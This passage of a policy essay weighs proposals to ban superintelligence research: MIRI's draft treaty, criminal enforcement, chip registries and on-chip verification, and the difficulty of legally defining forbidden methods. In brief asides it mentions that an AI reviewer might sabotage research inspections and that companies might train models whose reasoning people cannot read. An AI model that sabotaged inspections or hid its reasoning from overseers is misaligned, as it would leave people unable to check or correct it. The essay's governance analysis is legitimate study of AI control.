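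Under Article IX, each government would enforce the ban against individuals through a domestic agency, which would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Someone who discovered a prohibited method by accident could report it through a secure channel. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties open but say they may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also see a place for rewards. From 1994, for example, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere.

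In his 2026 paper, Scher estimates that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level. He expects researchers to fear prison and social stigma, and investors to withdraw because of the legal and financial risks. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

Even so, Scher's estimate is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares's. If 99.9% of researchers stopped and the rest carried on as before, 0.1% of the effort would remain, which is between a tenth and a hundredth of what Scher expects. The two guesses are not quite comparable, since one is about people who publish and the other is about all frontier research. But both come from the same institute, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how little anyone knows about how much research would continue.

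### Why the authors want to act early

Yudkowsky and Soares believe enforcement can stay mild if governments act soon. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that a cutting-edge AI currently requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity, so for now a ban would intrude on the average person's life no more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. But if chips and algorithms keep improving, they warn, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years. Measures against superintelligence would then have to be onerous, and even those would fail sooner.

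Some arithmetic in the draft agreement supports this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to reduce the size of the smallest cluster they monitor to a third each year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026), one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. After three years of unrestricted research, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to 16/3³, or about 0.6 of an H100, equivalent to two to six PCs. A year later, it would be two PCs at most.

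MIRI chose a low limit as a precaution, so this does not mean that anyone could train a superintelligence at home in four years. Barnett fears that a ban on methods would lead to mass surveillance, whereas Scher and colleagues think that unrestricted research would eventually leave governments with only people's home computers to monitor. They doubt that such monitoring would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

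Delay would also give AI systems time to take over more of the research. In a November 2025 post for MIRI about covert projects, Scher wrote that, as far as he knew, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress. In his June 2026 paper, he expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. His estimate of 1–10% depends on how people and investors respond to the law, but AI systems would not be deterred by the threat of prison. Someone with a capable model and enough hidden chips could do without human experts, who are few and relatively easy to find. Scher does see one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

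Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) also disputes the claim that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. He recalls that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building nuclear weapons. Proliferation turned out much slower than the pessimists had forecast, even though nobody has to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. He writes that for almost everyone, a rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data centre would add very little to what they must not do.

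That is true of data centres, but a ban on methods would be a much bigger addition for a student with a promising idea and a few chips. The nuclear example is also less reassuring if even one failure is too many. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty, and they consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

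### Whether deterring most researchers is enough

Yudkowsky argues that a ban must work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people on other continents too. If governments shut down 5% of AI research, he writes, everyone would still die. The delay would be less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

The same reasoning applies to a cut of 90% or 99%. Suppose that a dangerous system would take just over 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement starts. Inspectors would keep new methods out of every run they monitor, so leaving aside large hidden clusters, someone could build the system only when better methods had brought the requirement down to 10²² FLOP. That is a hundredfold improvement. At a factor of three per year it takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. How much longer it takes under a ban depends on how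 progress responds to effort:

| Research effort that remains | Time if progress is proportional to effort | Time if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 420 years | 42 years |

The square root only illustrates Yudkowsky's point about numbers of researchers, and the real relationship is unknown. In his November post, Scher gives another guess, which he calls an uncertain gut estimate, that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps 33% of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. At that rate, the hundredfold improvement would take about 13 years.

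Progress may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. Three discoveries of that size would more than use up the margin, possibly with little warning.

A ban that deters most researchers mainly delays the research, and whether the delay is enough depends on how people use it. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had, among other things, a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend). They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might also be too short. A few violations are tolerable for their purpose as long as the violators remain far from success.

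How close violators of a ban are to success depends partly on how many breakthroughs are still missing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it might take one more breakthrough, or five, before AI systems are smart enough to do AI research and build smarter successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers who continue despite the ban have a 20% chance of making any particular breakthrough within 20 years. If only one is missing, their chance of success is 20%. If five are missing and the chances are independent, it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The true chance would be higher, because a group good enough to make one breakthrough is more likely to make the next. Still, a ban with a few violators could be quite safe if five breakthroughs are missing and reckless if only one is.

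Violators would also need chips. Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them. If someone gathered just 10,000 of these, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Enforcers therefore have to deter researchers and also make a serious effort to keep hidden chips scattered.

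One reader of Scher's post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from running its own project. Cartels have money and an interest in unusual weapons, and they could recruit disgruntled researchers. Scher replied that few people have the necessary know-how, that most of them would be under strong social pressure not to defect, and that governments would crack down on chip smuggling. He also expects fewer surplus chips than the reader did, because people could still legally use them to run existing models. This is a reasonable answer for the next few years, while frontier AI needs rare skills and a lot of hardware. But cartels show that a profitable illegal business can survive determined policing for a long time. A ban on superintelligence would fail if even one project fully succeeded, whereas a drug law can do some good even if many shipments get through.

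Criminal law is least effective against a government's own secret project, because the researchers would be following orders. For such projects, the agreement relies on pressure from other states. A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the country to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, Article XII allows members to make narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Scher calls the general attitude "verification at gunpoint", meaning that governments would treat proof of compliance as a matter of survival.

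Yudkowsky defends such threats as lawful force, which people can predict and therefore avoid, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would want other countries to warn it plainly that they would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it shut down. A large data centre is an obvious target for such a threat, but a dozen government researchers working on better methods in an ordinary office, with no more chips than the agreement lets anyone own, would give other countries very little to find or destroy.

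## The view that chips should be controlled instead of methods

Some writers want governments to control chips and leave ideas mostly free, because the chips for training a frontier model fill a large building and are easier to find than a dozen researchers in an office. The graduate student could publish her optimiser and teach it to anyone. Governments would watch only the places with enough chips to use it on a frontier system.

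### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sums up the case by calling compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large clusters can be detected by the power they use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The electricity company would notice, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a distance. But climate simulations also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

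Compute is excludable because a government can keep people from getting chips. Someone who sells a chip no longer has it, which isn't true of a method. Compute is also quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical limit. The European Union's AI Act gives developers extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But according to Ansari, the regulators rely on the developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

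The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do. Governments could control where the hardware goes or have manufacturers build controls into the chips.

### Where controls would apply

Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers of very pure silicon with the help of patterned plates called photomasks. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy and which only a handful of companies make. Server manufacturers then build the chips into machines for data centres. Governments could step in at several points:

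- Equipment. Export controls already keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. A country without them has great difficulty making the most advanced chips in large numbers.
- Factories. In 2023, according to Ansari, the world had fewer than two dozen plants for chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. TSMC dominated the most advanced production, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory.
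- Sales. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Haydn Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give each such chip a unique number and record who holds it.
- Data centres. Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none left the building.

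In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Smuggled chips may have no paper trail. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile hardware and may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

The supply chain may not stay this narrow either. Ansari cites one analyst who considers Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key segments, and another who thinks some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also discusses a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls encourage the rival country to develop its own industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

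### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into levels by how ready they are for use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, export controls, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use |
| Near term (engineering, but no basic research) | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location |
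| Needs research and development | Counters that measure or cap a chip's FLOP, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

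300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres

away. A reply after four thousandths of a second puts it within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. One estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost of such a system below $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers.

Counting operations is harder. In a design by James Petrie, a chip has thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until it receives a new licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 transistors once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Nobody has built such a chip and tested it against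 those attacks.

Chips may not need perfect protection. A government with a good laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore thinks an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find. A back door inserted during design or manufacturing is a bigger worry because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready. On-chip controls would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, the controls would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari's pessimistic estimate is that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to impose them until about 2032, and the optimistic estimate is about 2036.

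The unfinished mechanisms matter most when an agreement allows some training runs and forbids others. A simple treaty would depend on them less, because inspectors can already count chips or check that they are switched off.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal of this kind is *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The group calls the scenario's "Plan A" a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving in the meantime. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

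The plan has these rules for hardware:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell their chips.
- Data centres register too, and must show inspectors that they are very secure against cyberattacks.
- Eventually, either the United States or China can halt the chips at any time through cryptographic software. Cruder switches would do until this is ready.
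- Data centres that train AI publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

*5 Plan A scenarios*, a response on LessWrong, describes another safeguard, which is to concentrate compute in countries outside the agreement, where foreign armed forces would watch it. A government that broke the agreement would risk losing those machines.

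Kokotajlo describes the rules as mostly about what people can do with giant clusters, not about ideas. The participating countries let one another see all their AI research instead of listing forbidden research in advance. If one country objects to a piece of research, they discuss it and may agree to ban it. For example, a new architecture might learn from less data but also be easier for people to understand, and the governments would have to weigh the danger against the benefit.

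The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes how this would work. Some data centres would only run approved models for customers. Others would do research and training, and anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments on the latest models. Code and records of experiments could leave these research centres, but the models' parameters would have to stay inside.

Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second helps protect models while letting methods out. Peter Barnett gives the size of the best open models as about one terabyte. Sending one out would take the entire connection for nearly 12 days, and the system would copy everything to a public database. A 100-kilobyte description of a new optimiser would get through in a tenth of a second.

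The project very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. It still prefers openness, because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If only a few officials and company employees could see the research, nobody else could catch their mistakes.

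Openness could also make companies less eager to find dangerous methods. Many current models write out their reasoning, which lets safety researchers check it. A company might gain an advantage by training a model to reason in a form that people can't read. Under Plan A, its competitors would see the method immediately, so the company would have little reason to give up the safety check.

Plan A would still place some limits on methods. The two governments would limit how fast companies could improve their algorithms, so that most progress came from larger training runs. They would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks. They could agree to keep the graduate student's optimiser out of every large cluster, even after she had published it.

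A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this much openness "a very tall order" in *Total research transparency would be nice*, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. They expect a more limited system in which independent auditors see the research. Companies would accept this more easily, but it would restore much of the incentive to find secret methods. The project's own team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists them as an area of substantial uncertainty.

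### Ordinary regulation or a surveillance state

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) responds to readers who called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian by comparing the rules to American ones for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors throughout the state can consult. Doctors and patients find this annoying, and there are occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people barely notice the rules.

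Alexander argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. He thinks chipmaking would go from about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries.

He also thinks people overlook how much similar regulation already exists. By his account, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers, and those customers to check the identity of theirs. Few people complained. But he describes the rules as part of a decision to sell certain chips to China, so the lack of protest is weak evidence of how people would react to a system covering every large buyer.

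The comparison with medicines is a convincing guide to how much surveillance chip factories would need, but a weaker one to who would be in charge, since no American drug company has to let China shut down its factory. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote switches for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

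### Phones, laptops and home servers

Alexander says nobody would take away an existing phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could link that many in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

This could change if advanced AI made the economy grow very fast. If the total amount of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, Plan A might limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that people could not train AI on them. Without such a boom, Alexander expects the total to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

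One of Alexander's readers runs a powerful home server on old data-centre parts, which become affordable as newer ones replace them, and fears having to register it. Others object to any chip that restricts what its owner may compute. They also doubt that a chip can be good at graphics and useless for AI, because both depend on huge numbers of multiplications and additions. They expect manufacturers to design chips just below any legal limit, and regulators to respond by extending the restrictions. Alexander's defenders reply that AI chips are already quite different from gaming chips, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines.

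Two past cases partly support the critics. When the United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, the new limits also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. In 2021, Nvidia began selling cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but within about a year miners had software that removed the restriction. Redesigned consumer chips might therefore inconvenience their owners without stopping anyone determined to train AI.

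Peter Barnett also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power over the internet instead. This would make chips easier to track, but people who want to own their machines would dislike it. Ansari reports the scholar Milton Mueller's view that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That conclusion would follow only if people could train frontier models on ordinary machines.

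Alexander concedes that Plan A would reduce freedom in a different way. After 2030, it would ban large companies from training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies would have to publish their methods instead, so that others with enough compute could build something similar. He worries that a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish. No one would search personal computers for older models, but ordinary users would have fewer ways to run a powerful AI under their own control.

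### Should research continue?

Chip controls alone may not work for long. Peter Barnett writes that some restrictions on AI research would probably be needed to restrain AI "for more than a few months", because better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. He does not define the exact scope of these restrictions, but would ideally limit them to work that increases general capabilities. He builds on the agreement proposed by Scher and other colleagues at MIRI. Plan A would also slow the development of methods, but it would let research continue under supervision, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop the dangerous research.

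The AI Futures Project also considers a ban on all AI research that needs large amounts of compute, and in its scenario such a ban lasts about six months in 2029. Chip declarations and physical inspections could enforce it without inspectors needing to see what the clusters were computing. Inside the data centre, stopping research would therefore require less monitoring than supervising it. But someone could still look for better methods on a few machines.

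One critic of Plan A fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm for a superhuman AI that needs only modest hardware. He would punish people for spreading advances and let only researchers with security clearances do the research. Ideally, he would close the AI companies and forbid anyone to fund or train new researchers. The United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories.

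Supporters of the plan replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. They also saw a problem with exchanging officials, because both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm and either could use it in secret. The critic agreed that this would be very dangerous, but he thought any delay was worthwhile.

Both sides want time, but they would use it differently. Supporters of Plan A expect any agreement to break down eventually, so they want alignment researchers to have access to the latest models and make as much progress as possible before then. The critic estimates a 98% chance that continued research ends in extinction or loss of human control, and he doubts that public scrutiny would change that figure much.

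A halt might also make cheating more rewarding. Under Plan A, a country with 100,000 hidden chips would be far behind the legal projects, whereas after a long halt the same chips might give it a decisive advantage. But the legal projects' lead would not reassure anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because a secret project could cause that without being ahead of its rivals.

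## Whether a law can say which methods are forbidden

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would argue about each piece of research as it came up. But if researchers can be imprisoned for using forbidden methods, the law has to define those methods beforehand, which is difficult when a spam filter and a chatbot learn in the same way.

The law could name a technique, a purpose, an effect or an outcome. Each gives officials a different question to answer and leads to different mistakes:

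| The law names | What an official decides, and when | Catches too much | Catches too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique, such as new optimisers | Whether a paper or program uses it, as soon as there is something to read | Better spam filters | The same gain by another route |
| A purpose, such as building superhuman AI | What the researchers intend, possibly before they start | Boastful start-ups with no chance of success | People who describe the same work differently |
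| An effect, such as cutting training compute by a quarter | How much a method saves, after someone has tested it | Methods that stop helping at a larger scale | Many small improvements that add up |
| An outcome, such as superintelligence | Where the work leads, with certainty only afterwards | Almost any work on learning, if officials guess | Everything until it is too late, if they wait |

### Lists of techniques

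The United States has some experience listing AI techniques, although for exports and not for research. In 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging" technologies that were essential to national security. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked the public how the department should identify them.

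The consultation listed 14 broad fields. The AI entry had 11 parts, among them neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), computer vision, language processing and planning. A ban on all of these would have covered most of AI, including translation software and chess programs. But the bureau was looking only for specific technologies within these fields. It also said it did not want to extend its powers to "fundamental research", which in export law broadly means research that scientists are free to publish.

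The AI rule that followed in January 2020 was tiny by comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send one kind of software anywhere except Canada. The law firm White & Case (2020) called it the bureau's first control on an emerging technology. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. The software also had to do four things:

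- let the user pick out objects, such as houses or vehicles, on a screen
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on examples with and without the object
- find the object in other pictures by matching its rotational pattern

Because the rule applied only to software with all four features, a version without the graphical screen would have escaped it.

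The control was temporary. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), the bureau renewed it twice, for a year each time. The bureau had intended to propose it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules, but the group did not hold its annual meeting in 2020.

Dave Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, criticised the rule in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* for containing no numbers. He pointed out that a government can allow exports of 15-nanometre chips and forbid 7-nanometre ones, and every exporter will know which chips are forbidden. A rule about software for satellite pictures is much easier to get round, because the same code might also analyse medical scans or video-game images. He thought only the fourth feature set the software apart from ordinary machine-learning work. He concluded that the more generally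 useful a technology is, the less a control on any one use achieves.

That is a serious problem for a law against general methods, which are useful almost everywhere. Aitel also thought export controls made little sense for technology that others could easily recreate or that was already available in countries such as China. This objection would matter less under a treaty, which could bind China too.

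### Stated aims

A law could forbid people to pursue a particular goal, whatever techniques they use. The post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) suggests making it a crime to write an artificial general intelligence (AGI), to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one. A statute might replace "AGI" with "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality".

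tsvibt claims to know almost nothing about policy and is not looking for a law that nobody could evade. Researchers generally want to publish their ideas and want society to approve of their work, so even a law with gaps would slow them down. Nor does tsvibt think that vagueness rules such a law out. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, so courts already judge states of mind. The police could presumably also shut down a company founded to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city before it smuggled any uranium, even if its staff had so far only done theory on a whiteboard.

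A ban on stated aims would immediately affect the big AI companies. OpenAI, for example, openly says it is trying to build AGI, and would have to stop recruiting and raising money for that purpose. But its engineers could keep improving the same models and call them coding assistants. tsvibt foresees this, and wants the definition to be broad enough to include a general AI scientist that its developers describe as a mere tool. Even a broad definition would probably miss a graduate student who just wants a faster optimiser.

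To prove a hidden aim, investigators would have to read messages and question colleagues. They already do this in fraud cases with ordinary warrants, so a law about aims does not by itself require mass surveillance. Such a law would work best against people who pursue AGI openly in a country that enforces it. Making sure that nobody pursues AGI anywhere, including in an intelligence agency, would be much harder.

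### Outcomes and warning signs

Some campaigners define the AGI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Katalina (2025) objects that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and a ban defined by extinction could not apply until nobody was left to enforce it.

This is a decisive objection to a law that applies only after the outcome has occurred. A law could instead forbid research that might lead to superintelligence, as laws against dangerous driving punish people who have not hit anyone. But courts know from long experience which kinds of driving cause crashes. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so two honest officials could disagree about whether the law forbids almost any paper on machine learning.

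Katalina also replies to tsvibt's point about murder. Society can survive if a court mistakes manslaughter for murder, and the threat of prison keeps most people well away from the line. A ban on AGI would more likely resemble the European Union's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring but relies mainly on fines. Katalina reads the act as letting a company build a banned system for internal tests. Companies would study the wording and stay just within it, as multinationals do with tax law. This is a prediction about what governments will do, and they could avoid the problem by choosing criminal penalties, which Scher and colleagues suggest might be needed.

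Katalina would define the ban by measurable warning signs and hold developers liable for any system that shows them, whatever the developers intended. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Inspectors treat the plutonium figure as roughly enough for one bomb, but countries may hold far more under inspection. As illustrations for AI, Katalina suggests the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

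These are properties of a finished model. An optimiser cannot replicate itself or deceive anyone, so a company might use thresholds like these to work out which systems it must not keep, but the student could not use them to find out whether she may publish. The MIRI plan also includes a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Few people would use it if they were liable regardless of intent, because a report could get them convicted, so the law would have to protect them.

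Campaigners can fairly reply that a slogan does not need the detail of a law. Supporters of the 1994 American ban on assault weapons campaigned under that name, and the law contained the details, including a ban on new magazines that held more than ten rounds. But a machine-learning method has no obvious number, like the capacity of a magazine, that a law could limit.

### Effects

The nearest equivalent is probably the compute that a method saves. A law could, for example, forbid any method that cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by more than 25%. Officials could test a method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing how much compute each needed to reach that capability.

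Nobody knows how much a method saves until someone runs an experiment, so a rule like this can stop people from spreading a method but not from discovering it. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large training runs, so to measure the saving at the frontier, officials would have to carry out a training run that the MIRI agreement forbids.

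Small savings also add up. If ten papers each save 10%, every one of them is legal, but if the savings are independent, together they reduce the compute needed to

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of the original amount. That is almost a threefold improvement, about as much as Scher and colleagues expect from a year of unrestricted research. A limit of 5% would catch all ten papers. It would also catch many others whose apparent savings came from random variation between training runs.

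### Three invented papers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft combines all four kinds of rule. It refers to superintelligence (an outcome), dramatic savings in compute (an effect), training spread over many sites (a technique) and methods optimised to evade the compute limits (a purpose). Three hypothetical papers show how hard the article would be to apply.

The graduate student tests her optimiser on language models with 100 million parameters and finds that it halves the compute they need. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. With 2 billion pieces, one run takes

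6 × 100 million × 2 billion = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is thousands of times below the level at which the draft requires permission. Officials might therefore hear of her work only when she submitted the paper for review. Besides settling whether a half is a "dramatic" saving, they would have to decide whether it would carry over to much larger, general-purpose systems. The draft itself is not consistent about the size of the saving, because the commentary by Scher and colleagues says that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train. Better drafting could fix that inconsistency, but officials would still have to forecast how the optimiser behaves at a larger scale.

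Training a standard image model on 50,000 scans to find lung tumours is clearly legal under the draft's exemption for particular applications. If a hospital group invented a way to learn from a tenth of the usual number of scans, its work would be less clearly legal, since the same method might work on text. Officials would have to read how the group trained its model rather than rely on the word "tumour" in the paper's title.

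Another group wants to detect deceptive models, so it develops an interpretability tool, which helps people understand what the parts of a model are doing. But the tool also shows which parts have stopped learning, and leaving these parts out of the rest of the training saves 30% of the compute. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Officials could class the tool as controlled and let the group continue under supervision, but to decide whether that was enough, they would have to guess who else would use the tool and what for. Prohibiting it could prolong the ban, because alignment researchers may need tools like this one to build the record of success that would end it.

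Only the ordinary version of the medical paper is an easy case. Scher himself writes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The draft leaves the hard cases to its Research Controls division, which Scher and colleagues compare to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. That agency decides day to day which nuclear weapons information stays secret. Few people outside government design nuclear weapons, so making the designs secret by default affects little other research. The same default for machine learning would delay tens of thousands of papers a year.

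### How many papers there are

NeurIPS (2025), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. The company IntuitionLabs reports that about 20,500 reviewers and nearly 1,900 senior organisers helped select them. The forum post *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025) reports that ICLR, another leading conference, received 19,797 submissions for 2026.

The two conferences received about 41,000 submissions in total, although some papers were probably counted twice because authors often send rejected work elsewhere. The total excludes other conferences, papers that appear only on arXiv (a website where researchers post work before peer review) and research that companies don't publish.

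A government could afford to have someone look at all of these submissions. An official who checked five papers a day for 220 working days would check 1,100 a year, so 38 officials could look at every submission once. But they could do little more than skim each one, and a paper like the student's might take days to check. The conferences manage only because thousands of researchers in the same field help review the papers, and after a ban, many of those researchers would have a personal interest in which methods were forbidden. But there would probably be fewer papers, and Scher would require only high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results for review.

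### What software could do

Scher suggests that automated classifiers could screen research plans, code and papers, and pass only suspicious cases to human inspectors. Suppose that 400 of 40,000 papers contain restricted research, and that the software flags 95% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag

0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 39,600 = 380 + 1,980 = 2,360 papers

About 21 full-time officials could examine the flagged papers at two days each. Examining all 40,000 papers that carefully without the software would take about 360. Automation could therefore make the workload manageable, but five out of six flagged papers would be harmless, and 20 restricted ones would get through. Those 20 might well include the most original ideas, because a classifier that learns from past examples is likely to be worst at recognising something new. Missing one method as important as the transformer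 could matter more than catching a hundred minor improvements.

Software also needs examples that people have already classified. If experts disagree about the interpretability tool, a classifier trained on their decisions will not show who was right. Authors with access to the classifier could keep rewriting a paper until it passed. Scher warns that users might trick an AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might try to sabotage the inspections. He expects that registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses.

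AI could also increase the number of papers that officials have to check. NeurIPS (2026) announced that authors submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, must write them substantially themselves. The organisers consider AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review. A government office that screened research would also receive large numbers of them.

A ban on software methods might work better if officials had an easier question to answer. Under the MIRI draft's approved list for medium-sized training runs, inspectors have to decide whether the code matches something they already know, not predict where a new method will lead. But this makes the ban much broader, because the hospital group could not use its new trick in a run of this size until someone approved it, even if it was harmless. The student's experiments would be too small for the list to apply. Scher's own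 version would also allow new methods that are irrelevant to frontier AI, but someone would have to judge which methods are relevant.

### Testing the categories on real papers

Before putting a ban into law, governments could test how consistently officials would apply its categories by having two groups classify the same papers independently. The organisers of NeurIPS ran a similar experiment in 2014, in which two committees independently judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. However, accepting a paper for its quality is a different decision from banning it.

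Several independent panels could receive the text of Article VIII and 1,000 papers that are a few years old and not famous enough for the panel members to recognise. Some of the papers should be rewritten to try to hide what their methods are good for. Each panel would mark the papers it wanted to prohibit. The organisers would then check which methods had ended up in large models, as far as developers have published this, and how much compute those methods saved.

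The organisers should not put much weight on the overall rate of agreement. Two panels that each prohibit 100 of the 1,000 papers could agree on 900 decisions, or 90%, and still prohibit only 50 of the same papers. Each panel would then allow half of the papers the other prohibited.

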